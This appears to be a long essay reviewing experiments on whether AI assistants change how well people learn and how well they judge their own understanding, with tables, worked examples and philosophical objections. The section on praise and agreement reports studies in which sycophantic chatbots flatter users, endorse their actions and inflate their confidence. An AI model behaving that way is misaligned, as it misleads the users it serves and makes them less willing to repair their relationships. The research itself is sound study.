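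Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that the drop in "I don't know" therefore can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The experimenters offered them an assistant, nobody told them whether their answers were right, and most had presumably used assistants that get most everyday questions right, so they had reason to expect accuracy. Someone who trusts a normally accurate clock that has stopped will be late, but they have not reasoned badly.

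With a good assistant, saying "I don't know" less often can be the right response. Suppose the assistant answers about 90% of the questions correctly and the payment rule is the same. Someone who always repeats its answer earns 8 cents per question on average, and would earn less by leaving questions blank at random. They could earn more only by recognising some of the wrong answers and leaving those questions blank. A fall in "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% would then be no cause for concern in itself, but it would matter whether the few questions still left blank were the ones the assistant had got wrong.

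We also can't tell from the experiments how often ordinary users are in this position. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on one, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the others. A person using one of those assistants would have answered more questions than an unaided person and probably got more of them right. Six questions about films are also a narrow sample, and being wrong about a turtle's colour matters less than being wrong about a medicine, so people have less reason to hesitate.

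These results look like the opposite of those from the internet experiment by Ferguson, McLean and Risko, in which people with internet access said "I don't know" slightly more often. The order of events probably explains the difference. Participants in the internet experiment got to see the answer by saying "I don't know", while Marcoccia's participants could get an answer from the assistant before deciding whether to say it. An assistant that asked people for their own answer before giving its own might therefore preserve some of their willingness to say "I don't know", but neither experiment tested this.

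Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people cut back on saying "I don't know" just as much when the assistant is usually right. An experimenter could test this by giving different groups assistants that are right on 10%, 50% and 90% of the questions, starting with a few practice questions and feedback so that people can learn how accurate their assistant is. If people judge the assistant sensibly, those with the least accurate one should say "I don't know" about as often as people without an assistant.

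## Predicting what one can do without the assistant

People who use an assistant sometimes have to manage without it, such as in an exam, at a job interview or somewhere with no phone signal. Suppose the boiler owner uses an assistant to size the radiators for ten rooms and gets nine right. The owner's sister then asks for the same help next month at a remote cottage with no phone signal. Before agreeing, the owner has to predict how many rooms they would get right without the assistant.

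This is a forecast of the unaided score. If F is the forecast and U is the score the person later gets alone, the error is F − U, and

Assistant's effect on the error = its effect on F − its effect on U

As with web search, an assistant can therefore make people overestimate themselves just by reducing what they learn. People can also learn more from it than they notice, and so underestimate themselves. To tell which happened, a researcher needs predicted and actual scores from people who used the assistant and from similar people who did not.

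### Practice and lasting learning

The nine correct radiators are a poor basis for the forecast. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what people can do while they practise, from learning, which is the lasting change that shows up later and on new problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this distinction classical and cites a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork. During practice the method is fresh, an example is often in view, and one problem resembles the next, so someone can do well then and badly a month later. People who space out their practice, or try to recall a method instead of rereading it, often do worse at the time but remember more afterwards.

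With an assistant, part of the practice score is also the assistant's work. People who base their forecast partly on how practice went will make the same kind of error as those who mistake a search engine's knowledge for their own, and the same formula applies:

F = U + w(A − U)

Here A is the practice score and w is the weight they give it. Assistants can make the gap between A and U very large.

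### A school experiment with two versions of GPT-4

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The school had placed students in classrooms at random, and the researchers assigned each classroom to one of three conditions for the practice period.

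One group had only textbooks and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions to give hints but not the answer. These instructions also included the correct solution and common student mistakes.

In practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students without AI, and the GPT Tutor students did about as well as them. These percentages are relative to low scores, so the marks out of 100 in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, are also useful.

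| | Practice | Exam alone | Believed exam result | Believed learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 | | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −0.02 ± 0.15 | −0.08 ± 0.16 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | +0.13 ± 0.11 | +0.07 ± 0.11 |

The last two columns come from a survey at the end of each session. They show how far each group's beliefs differed from those of students without AI, in units of roughly one standard deviation, with 95% margins of error.

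GPT Base students did worse on the exam but did not report doing worse or learning less. GPT Tutor students did no better but believed they had. Neither AI group differed reliably from the others in how much they thought they had learned, so Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* overstates the result in saying that students who used AI were overly optimistic about their learning. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) is more accurate in saying that GPT Base students felt they had learned as much as their peers.

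We can't tell from the survey whether GPT Base students noticed their loss of 5.4 points or missed it entirely. Students' grades from the previous year give a rough way to estimate how much lower they would have rated their exam if they had noticed. A difference in past grades that predicted 10 more points on the exam also predicted a rating about 0.19 higher. At that rate, students who fully noticed the loss would have rated their exam about 0.10 lower. The estimated drop is 0.02, but 0.10 is well within the margin of error.

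The evidence of misjudgment is firmer for GPT Tutor, the version that did not harm learning. At the same conversion rate, students who used it believed they had scored about 7 points higher than students without AI, but the two groups scored about the same.

The weighting formula is one possible explanation. If all three groups gave practice a weight of one fifth, GPT Tutor students would have thought they were about 7 points ahead of the students without AI, and GPT Base students would have thought they were about 2 points behind. The converted beliefs are 7 points ahead and 1 point behind. Those figures have margins of 6 to 8 points, so the close match could easily be luck. But it suggests that a tutor can protect what students learn and still mislead them about how much they learned, by making practice go very well.

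Students also reported these beliefs after the exam, so they weren't forecasts. Koch infers from this experiment that people who rely on AI lose the signal of how far their independent performance has slipped, but these students had just received that signal by taking an exam alone. A forecast made before the exam could have been considerably less accurate, or it might have shown that the students knew they had been copying.

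Students in the GPT Base group copied a lot. In each session, between a quarter and just over a third of their first messages only asked for the answer, and about as many pasted in the question. Practice counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answers, but they concluded that relying on it harmed learning more than its mistakes did. Students in both AI groups were willing to give up exam time to have GPT, about 2.5 minutes in the GPT Base group and 3.7 in the GPT Tutor group. This is surprising because GPT had not raised either group's exam scores, though it had raised their practice scores, which also counted.

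### Lower scores do not show that people were unaware

Other researchers have found that people learn less with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a trial by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who learned with an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without one.

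FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues in which students practised maths unsupervised and then took a supervised placement test. Before ChatGPT, students got about 80% of word problems right on the test. Afterwards they got about 60% right, even though they did better on the same kinds of problem in practice. Scores on graphing problems, which were harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall. This was not an experiment, so other changes over those years may have contributed, but they would have had to lower scores on word problems without lowering scores on graphing problems.

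Both results concern U and don't show what happened to F. Drivers who follow a satnav across an unfamiliar city learn little about the route, and most would admit it if asked to drive back without one. The engineers may likewise have known that they hadn't learned the library. If their forecasts fell by as much as their scores, the assistant harmed their learning but left their self-knowledge intact. They could then have decided sensibly whether to study the library or keep using the assistant.

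*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes a related complaint that data on AI adoption mostly record how workers use existing skills and seldom whether they are forming new ones. Experiments that test people without the assistant fill that gap, but it is easy to leave out a question asking participants what score they expect.

### Learning more without feeling it

People can also learn more with an assistant. Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the sessions, chosen at random, allowed AI, with a ChatGPT account open on the screen, and the other half forbade it. Everyone then took a five-question test alone. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another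 essay, also alone.

Students without AI got 56.3% right on the first test, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, students without AI got 49.5% right, and those who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Students in the AI sessions broke the test rules more often, so part of the first gain was probably due to cheating. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of that gain.

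The extra learning did not make students with AI feel more knowledgeable than those without it. Just before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. Ratings among students without AI had risen from 1.56 at the start to 4.79, and access to AI changed this by only 0.02 points. A week later the difference was 0.18, which could be due to chance. Students with AI enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points on a ten-point scale, so learning can be more enjoyable without inflating people's sense of what they know.

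In the second session, students also guessed how many test questions they had got right. The average guess was 37.5% without AI and 37.2% with it, while the average score was 51.0%, so both groups underestimated their scores. AI lowered the average guess by 0.3 points and raised the average score by 5.1. By the formula at the start of this section, it therefore shifted the error by −5.4 points, towards underestimation. In the Turkish school, if GPT Base students' beliefs really didn't change, the shift was +5.4 points, towards overestimation.

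Students who had used AI estimated that it had made a difference of 3.8 points to their own score, close to the true 5.1. Students who had been forbidden to use it estimated that it would have made a difference of 25.2 points. They may greatly overestimate how much AI helps learning, or they may have answered a different question by imagining that they had ChatGPT open during the test. In the law-school-test experiments, people who had used ChatGPT did overrate its help, but only by a question or two out of 20.

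Time may be one reason AI helped these students and harmed the Turkish ones. Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes learning, so students who let ChatGPT draft text had time left to read, whereas at home they might have stopped. Contractor and Reyes point to how students used the tool. From the chat logs, they classed 49% of AI users as working with ChatGPT, mostly by having it explain things, and 32% as having it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays that were better by 0.54 standard deviations while they had AI and by 0.02 a week later. Their lead on the tests shrank from 0.33 to 0.19, while the lead of those who worked with it shrank from 0.44 to 0.29. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so these two groups may have differed to begin with. Still, students who judged their ability by the essay they had just handed in would have been badly misled if ChatGPT had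 written much of it.

The harm in Turkey isn't typical of the experiments so far. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and estimated the average effect of AI on learning at +0.18 standard deviations, with results ranging from clear losses to clear gains. The losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

### A statistics course where AI users were too modest

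*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of students in a four-week course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, one had unrestricted access to a chatbot, and one had the same chatbot and training in how to use it. The training taught students to ask for reasoning and one hint at a time, and to check the replies. Students took all quizzes and the final exam unaided. After each topic, they rated their understanding from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied this rating by 10 and subtracted the quiz score, so a positive gap counts as overconfidence.

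| Unaided score, with gap in brackets | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 2 | 65 (−7) | 57 (−15) | 67 (−7) |
| Topic 3 | 53 (+2) | 58 (−5) | 62 (−7) |
| Topic 4 | 50 (+17) | 57 (−14) | 73 (−1) |
| Final exam | 56 (+8) | 56 (−8) | 70 (+4) |

Students with unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident throughout. Students without AI were clearly overconfident on the last topic and, less clearly, about the final exam. Those with guided AI made the most accurate predictions on both. If chatbots generally inflated people's sense of what they could do alone, the students with unrestricted AI should have been overconfident compared with those without AI.

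Adding each gap to its score gives the average self-rating, which on topic 4 was about 67 for students without AI, 42 for those with unrestricted AI and 72 for those with guided AI. Students with unrestricted AI scored about as well as students without AI but rated themselves much lower. They therefore looked modest for a different reason than the Middlebury students, who had learned more than they realised. Perhaps they knew how much of their practice the chatbot had done and allowed for it, or even allowed too much.

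They may also have started out less confident, since they had averaged 57 on the first quiz, before the groups were separated, compared with 67 for the students without AI. The study's design also makes any explanation uncertain. The researchers balanced the groups by hand on first-week scores instead of assigning students at random, and analysed only the 37 of 50 students who had missed fewer than two topics. They then moved four students between the two AI groups based on how they had actually used the chatbot. Amanlou and colleagues call the calibration results exploratory.

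Whether the gaps are positive or negative also depends on an arbitrary conversion from ratings to quiz scores. A student who rates their understanding at 7 out of 10 hasn't predicted a score of 70, and a harder quiz would have made every group look more confident relative to its scores. Comparisons between groups are safer because every group took the same quiz and used the same rating scale.

The advantage of guided AI is also smaller than the averages suggest. On topic 4 the average gap was almost zero, but across the course only 43% of the guided group's ratings were within 10 points of the score, compared with 39% for unrestricted AI and 33% for no AI. With about a dozen students in each group, the difference between 43% and 39% is only one or two ratings. Students with guided AI who rated their understanding of the whole course higher did tend to do better on the final exam, with a correlation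 of 0.90. The correlation was 0.75 without AI, which is not reliably lower in groups this small, and 0.25 with unrestricted AI.

The fourth topic does illustrate how poorly students' practice scores can predict their quiz scores. The unrestricted group averaged 66 in practice, while the guided group and the group without AI each averaged 52. The guided group then had the highest quiz scores.

### The direction of the error

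The next table covers the studies in which people judged themselves. It also includes the ChatGPT users from the research using a law school test, who estimated how they would have done without ChatGPT but did not take the test without it.

| Study and condition | Unaided score compared with no AI | Was there a forecast of it? | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 17% lower | No, a judgment after the exam | Perhaps too optimistic compared with students without AI |
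| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | About the same | No, a judgment after the exam | Too optimistic compared with students without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | 5.1 points higher after a week | No, a guess after the test and ratings of knowledge | Too modest, as were students without AI |
| Amanlou and colleagues, unrestricted AI | About the same | No, a rating of understanding | Too modest |
| Amanlou and colleagues, guided AI | Higher, but uncertain | No, a rating of understanding | Close on average |
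| Fernandes and colleagues, with ChatGPT | Not measured for ChatGPT users | An estimate for the same test | Unknown |

In the two largest experiments with an unaided test, students' self-judgments changed much less than they would if AI simply inflated confidence. GPT Base students learned less and Middlebury students learned more, but neither group's view of its own performance differed detectably from that of students without AI. In these two results, the error came mostly from students not noticing how the assistant had helped or hurt their learning. The exceptions are GPT Tutor, which best fits the idea of inflated confidence, and the Tehran course, which points in the opposite direction.

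Two experiments from earlier sections also disagree. The one by Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides points to overestimation, while in *Designing Against Deskilling* people underestimated their final scores whether or not they had used AI.

In Ward's experiments on internet search, people predicted their scores on an unaided test and then took it, but no study in the table does the same for an assistant. Asking people to judge themselves after an exam is a weak substitute for a prediction, because they learn a good deal about what they don't know by taking it. The boiler owner has to decide whether to practise on a few more rooms before leaving for the cottage, and the only evidence is how well things went with the assistant.

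## Why the sense of understanding can outrun understanding

People can't directly observe how well they understand a subject like heat pumps. They infer it from cues, such as how easily they followed the explanation, how sure the assistant sounded and how often they got stuck. An assistant inflates people's sense of understanding if it changes one of these cues in a way that makes them think they've learned more than they have. People can also overestimate their understanding by counting information they could look up as their own knowledge. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

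### Fluency

Finding a text easy is often a sign of knowing the subject. Someone who knows how a fridge works, for example, will read a page about heat pumps quickly. But a page can also be easy because the writer put the steps in order and explained every term. This ease, which psychologists call fluency, feels the same in both cases, so readers who attribute all of it to their own knowledge will overestimate how well they understand the subject. Assistants write text that is easy to read on almost any topic, partly because training on human ratings favours fluent answers.

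The standard demonstration uses lecturers. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter, Miko Wilford and two colleagues showed students a five-minute video of a lecturer who spoke either smoothly or unclearly and haltingly, while avoiding eye contact in the second version. Students who watched the smooth lecturer expected to remember more, but the two groups remembered about the same amount. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

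A later replication, *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020), complicates this. In three experiments, people watched a video, predicted how much they would remember, wrote down what they could recall, and then repeated the process with a second video. The fluent lecturer generally raised predictions, even for the second video, after people had already tested themselves once. But people also remembered more of what the fluent lecturer said, so their higher predictions were at least partly right. Fluency misled them only to the extent that it raised predictions more than recall. The same may be true of a clear answer from an assistant.

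Students in a Harvard physics course learned more from a class with group work than from a lecture, but felt they had learned less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, which randomly split 149 students into two groups. Each group had one class of each kind. In the lecture class, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the group-work class, students tried the problems on the same handout in small groups before seeing the same solutions. After the group-work class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test, but their agreement that they had learned a great deal was 0.56 standard deviations lower.

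The students rated their agreement with a statement instead of predicting a score, so we can't tell whether they overestimated what they had learned from the lecture or underestimated what they had learned from the group work. The two classes also differed in both smoothness and effort. Deslauriers and colleagues tried to isolate smoothness by asking whether the instructor was effective at teaching, which students said they took to mean clear, organised and flowing. Students who rated the instructor as more effective felt they had learned more, and once the researchers allowed for this, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned. But students who feel they have learned a lot have good reason to call the instructor effective, so the causation could run the other way.

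Fluency does not seem to mislead everyone equally. Unlike the Harvard students, medical students in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more in the active session than in the lecture. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. The Harvard data fit this, since the feeling of learning was more closely related to test scores among students who already knew more physics. People often ask assistants about subjects that are new to them, which is when they would be most likely to judge their understanding by how easy an explanation feels.

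Fluency can't explain every difference between assistants and other sources. In Aslanov and Felmer's study, chatbot users and page readers saw identical texts, so something else must have widened the gap between the chatbot users' expectations and their later self-ratings. Fluency better explains why people overrate their understanding after any clear account, including a good textbook's.

### Length and detail

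A long explanation can look like the work of someone who knows the subject well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length affects people's confidence. They showed 301 people answers from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

In the main comparison, 179 participants saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or none. Each answer also included the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5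 is chance.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy in general, but that result is less informative because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone used to an assistant that does better on everyday questions would naturally guess too high. The finding about length doesn't have this problem, because the researchers rotated the explanation styles across the same questions.

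All these ratings were of the AI's answer. Believing that the assistant is probably right about heat pumps is different from believing that you understand heat pumps. Koch infers the second belief from the first, arguing that readers find it hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from having merely read a fluent one. This is plausible, but a longer explanation also gives readers more chances to get confused. Someone who reads four paragraphs on the thermodynamics of refrigerants may trust the assistant more but feel less confident in their own understanding.

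An experimenter could test this by giving people a long or a short explanation, asking them to rate both the answer and their own understanding, and then having them explain the subject unaided. If the longer explanation raised only their ratings of the answer, length would not be a cause of the illusion. Some extra detail may even help. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgment of their own knowledge when they showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

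### Confidence taken over from the AI

People who make decisions together tend to become similarly confident, perhaps because they imitate one another without noticing. If people do this with an AI system too, someone who works with a confident assistant could become surer of their own answers without getting better at the task.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people guess from a few facts, such as occupation and years of education, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was a prediction program that displayed a percentage, not a chatbot. It was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. In the middle stage, people gave their own guess and confidence before seeing the AI's for that case, so any influence from the AI had to carry over from earlier cases.

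People's average confidence in their own guesses moved closer to the AI's by 0.42 standard deviations in the middle stage, and was still 0.30 closer once the AI was no longer available. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. The effect of this shift on their self-judgment depended on their initial confidence. Someone who was 72% confident and right 64% of the time overestimated by 8 points, and moving up to 76% increased this to 12. Someone with the same accuracy who was 90% confident overestimated by 26 points, and moving down to 85% reduced this to 21. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made most people's self-judgment worse.

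The result has other possible explanations, because everyone worked with the same AI and nobody did all three stages without one. Most people were less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern too. Koch writes that people stayed more confident after working with a high-confidence AI, which suggests a comparison with a low-confidence AI, but the experiment did not include one.

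The obvious next test would add that comparison. If people copy the AI's confidence, an equally accurate AI that reported 60% confidence should make them less sure of themselves. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with less confident AIs as a remedy, which would also test this explanation.

Telling people after each guess whether they were right weakened the effect. The shift that remained after the AI was removed was 0.41 standard deviations without this feedback and 0.18 with it, and the smaller shift could be due to chance. Most conversations with an assistant resemble the version without feedback, because nobody tells users whether their answers are right.

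The best evidence from a chatbot suggests that users do not adopt its confidence. In the first law-school-test experiment, people's estimates of what they could do alone stayed the same, whereas they should have risen if people had adopted ChatGPT's confidence. But ChatGPT did not display a percentage after every answer, and people may copy an explicit number more readily than a tone.

### Praise and agreement

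Assistants often tell people that their ideas are good. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. It could lead people to judge themselves too favorably, because they may take a compliment at face value or treat the assistant's agreement as independent evidence that they are right.

The second mistake is easy to make even for someone who reasons carefully. Suppose the boiler owner thinks it equally likely that heat pumps do or don't work badly in stone cottages. If they do, 80% of cottage owners with heat pumps will complain of the cold, and if they don't, 40% will. Three complaints from randomly chosen owners should raise the suspicion from 50% to 89%:

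0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 0.89

But if the assistant picked three complaints because they fit what the boiler owner already believes, it could have found them whether or not that belief is true. The complaints are then not evidence for the belief, and the right figure is still 50%. Someone who doesn't realise how the assistant chose the examples will become much more confident without learning anything.

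*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a way to test whether agreement creates confidence without knowledge. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot that confirmed their guesses, one that contradicted them, or an ordinary one. The most telling prediction, which must hold if the explanation is right, is that among people who never find the rule, those who use the confirming chatbot will gain more confidence than those who use the contradicting one.

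The most direct evidence on self-rated ability comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves relative to others, according to the headline of PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. They also made people's political attitudes more extreme. A short chat about politics doesn't make anyone more able, so the boost to self-ratings can't reflect learning. But it isn't a measure of understanding, because people can think they are cleverer than most and still know that they couldn't explain a heat pump.

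Agreement can also make people more confident that they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study with 2,405 participants, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In the experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Their willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

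These studies support the idea that agreement changes how people see themselves, but people can become overconfident without it. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" even when the assistant's answers were stored copies that couldn't respond to what they said. Praise is more likely to matter when people bring the assistant their own ideas, for example by asking whether their explanation of a heat pump is right.

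### Missing effort and authorship

People discover gaps in their knowledge when a task becomes difficult. Someone working out by hand which radiator a room needs may realise that they don't know how to allow for the windows. If the assistant does the calculation, they get the right radiator without discovering that gap, and may see no reason to ask about windows. In *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review chapter, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues cite evidence that people are least curious when they have no idea what an answer is or are too sure of it.

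Students often hand this kind of work to AI tools. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools and found that students mainly used them to extract answers, even though teachers had designed most of the tools to guide students with questions and hints. The study measured how students behaved, not how they judged their own understanding.

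The best evidence that this affects self-judgment comes from research on web search. In Flanagin and Lew's study, participants made lower forecasts when they had to write down an answer first.

Some of the school results don't fit the idea that missing effort inflates self-judgment. If it did, the Turkish students who could copy from GPT Base should have been more overoptimistic than those who got hints from GPT Tutor, but the evidence of overoptimism was clearer in the GPT Tutor group. In Tehran, students with unrestricted AI underestimated themselves. However, the exam the Turkish students had just taken may have made up for the missing effort.

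The results may also be mixed because people draw opposite conclusions from effort. They take getting stuck as a sign that they don't understand, but an hour of work as a sign that they have learned something. An assistant removes both signals, so it can raise or lower people's opinion of what they know. The Harvard students seem to have relied on the feeling of being stuck, since they took their struggle with the problems as a sign of poor learning. Melumad and Yun's assistant users spent less time and felt they had learned less, perhaps because they judged their learning by the work they had put in.

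People may also judge themselves by work that is only partly theirs. Koch points out that before assistants, a novice's essay usually read like the work of a novice, so writers could learn something about their ability from it. With an assistant, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's. If Koch is right that people judge themselves by their output, such work will mislead them about their ability.

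The evidence for Koch's prediction is only indirect. In the first law-school-test experiment, people who described ChatGPT as a partner overestimated their scores by more than those who mostly copied its answers. Feeling like co-authors may have led them to think better of the result. But people who think highly of their work may also be more inclined to say "we did this", and both groups were judging the score they got with ChatGPT, not what they could score alone. The unchanged estimates of unaided ability are evidence against a strong version of the prediction.

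To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher could give all participants the same heating plan but let half of them make choices along the way that don't affect the result, such as the order of the rooms. All participants would then predict how well they could draw up another plan alone, and then draw one up. If authorship inflates self-judgment, those who made choices should predict higher scores than the others but not achieve them.

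### What an assistant's wording could change

An assistant's developers have the most direct control over how confident it sounds. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers distinguished right from wrong fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only about 0.6, so the explanations did not convey all the information in those probabilities. The researchers also reanalyzed the ratings they had collected, keeping only those for answers whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's judgments were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, although their own choices of answer were no more accurate. This suggests that changing only an assistant's wording can help people recognize when to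 doubt its answers.

Developers can also shorten explanations. In the experiments so far, this has reduced people's confidence in the answer, but none measured its effect on how people judged their own understanding. Making answers less fluent seems unwise because people may learn less from them, as Wilford and colleagues' participants did from the disfluent lecturer.

A change of tone is unlikely to be enough to counter sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the AI's effect on people in conflicts did not weaken when it sounded neutral and machine-like, or when they were told that the response came from an AI. An assistant that agrees in a neutral tone with a mistaken explanation of heat pumps still confirms the mistake. To avoid this, it has to say that the explanation is wrong.

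Missing effort and authorship depend more on who does the work. An assistant can hedge every figure in a heating plan and say that it did the calculations, but the boiler owner still won't have tried to size a radiator, and so won't have found out which rooms they can't size one for.

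## Whether it matters if the assistant is always at hand

A boiler owner who can't size a radiator alone may never have to, because the assistant will usually be there to do it. Anyone who still thinks it matters if people overrate their own understanding needs an argument, and it could go like this:

1. People use their sense of understanding to decide when to check something, ask for help, stop learning or advise others.
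2. Assistants can push that sense above what people can actually do.
3. The error is costly in situations that we can identify.
4. Assistants should therefore avoid causing it.

Each step is open to a serious objection, and two of the objections come from philosophers who were writing long before ChatGPT.

### Feeling clear and stopping

People don't always act on their self-judgments. In the research that Fraundorf and colleagues review, people were more likely to look something up or ask for help when they were less confident, but some didn't ask even when they knew they were unsure. Asking takes time, and a boss may think less of the person who asks. Learners also pick topics because they find them interesting, or go through material in the order they first saw it. In laboratory studies, people learned more when they chose what to study, but a meta-analysis of classroom studies found little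 or no benefit. Correcting someone's self-judgment might therefore not change what they do.

This objection is probably weaker for assistants than for colleagues. Asking an assistant takes seconds and nobody is watching, so whether people ask depends more on whether they feel any need to.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. People need some quick rule like this because nobody can investigate everything fully, and Nguyen doesn't regard them as lazy for using it. But people who understand a subject can easily sort new cases, see connections and produce explanations, so a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy will seem clear even if it is wrong. Conspiracy theories have this effect because they offer a ready explanation for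 everything. So do university metrics that reduce an education to scores, which are easy to average and compare. Nobody has to intend the effect. Nguyen compares it to that of an excellent pastry shop, which makes healthy eating harder even if nobody means any harm. An assistant that gives a clear answer to almost any question fits the description well, although it isn't one of Nguyen's examples.

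An accurate assistant would make the feeling a better guide to whether an answer is true, but not to whether the reader could explain it. Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that ease is a good guide to truth when most of the claims people meet are true, and a better one as that majority grows. But if an assistant were always right and always clear, every answer would feel understood, including those the reader had barely followed.

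Another reply is to ignore the feeling of understanding and test the understanding itself. The philosopher J. D. Trout recommends this for science, where a good model makes good predictions. Nguyen answers that people making everyday decisions seldom have time for such tests. They may still discover their mistakes without testing for them, as engineers with a bad theory of bridges do when the bridges fall down. But Fraundorf and colleagues point out that doctors often don't learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway, goes elsewhere or dies.

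Nguyen presents the stopping signal as a plausible hypothesis and calls for more experiments on it. The paper's remedy, learning to be suspicious of ideas that are too easy to take in, will probably help only a little. Fraundorf and colleagues report that when experimenters told people that ease is a misleading sign of learning and asked them to disregard it, people did not entirely manage to do so.

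### Person and tool as one thinker

The evidence that assistants lead people to overestimate their own understanding is mixed, but the argument only requires that they sometimes do. A more basic objection is that the argument uses the wrong standard, because it compares what people think they can do with what they can do without an assistant.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because he uses his notebook as she uses her memory. If an assistant can serve the same purpose, "I understand heat pumps" might be true of the boiler owner and the assistant as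 a pair. Together they can explain every step, so a self-rating that looks inflated beside the owner's unaided score would be correct for the pair.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, automatically accepts what he reads there, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. They thought the internet of 1998 would probably fail several of the conditions. An assistant on a phone does better because it is nearly always available, and Shaw and Nave's participants came close to accepting an assistant's advice automatically. But its answer to a new question fails the last condition, because the user has never accepted that answer before. In an interview quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people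 to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building such hybrid systems as part of our basic nature.

Otto's notebook holds a fact, though, and understanding involves more than having the right text available. The boiler owner and the assistant can explain only what the owner thinks to ask about. Someone who understands why frost is a problem will raise it when choosing where to put the outdoor unit, but an owner who has to look up the explanation may never ask about it.

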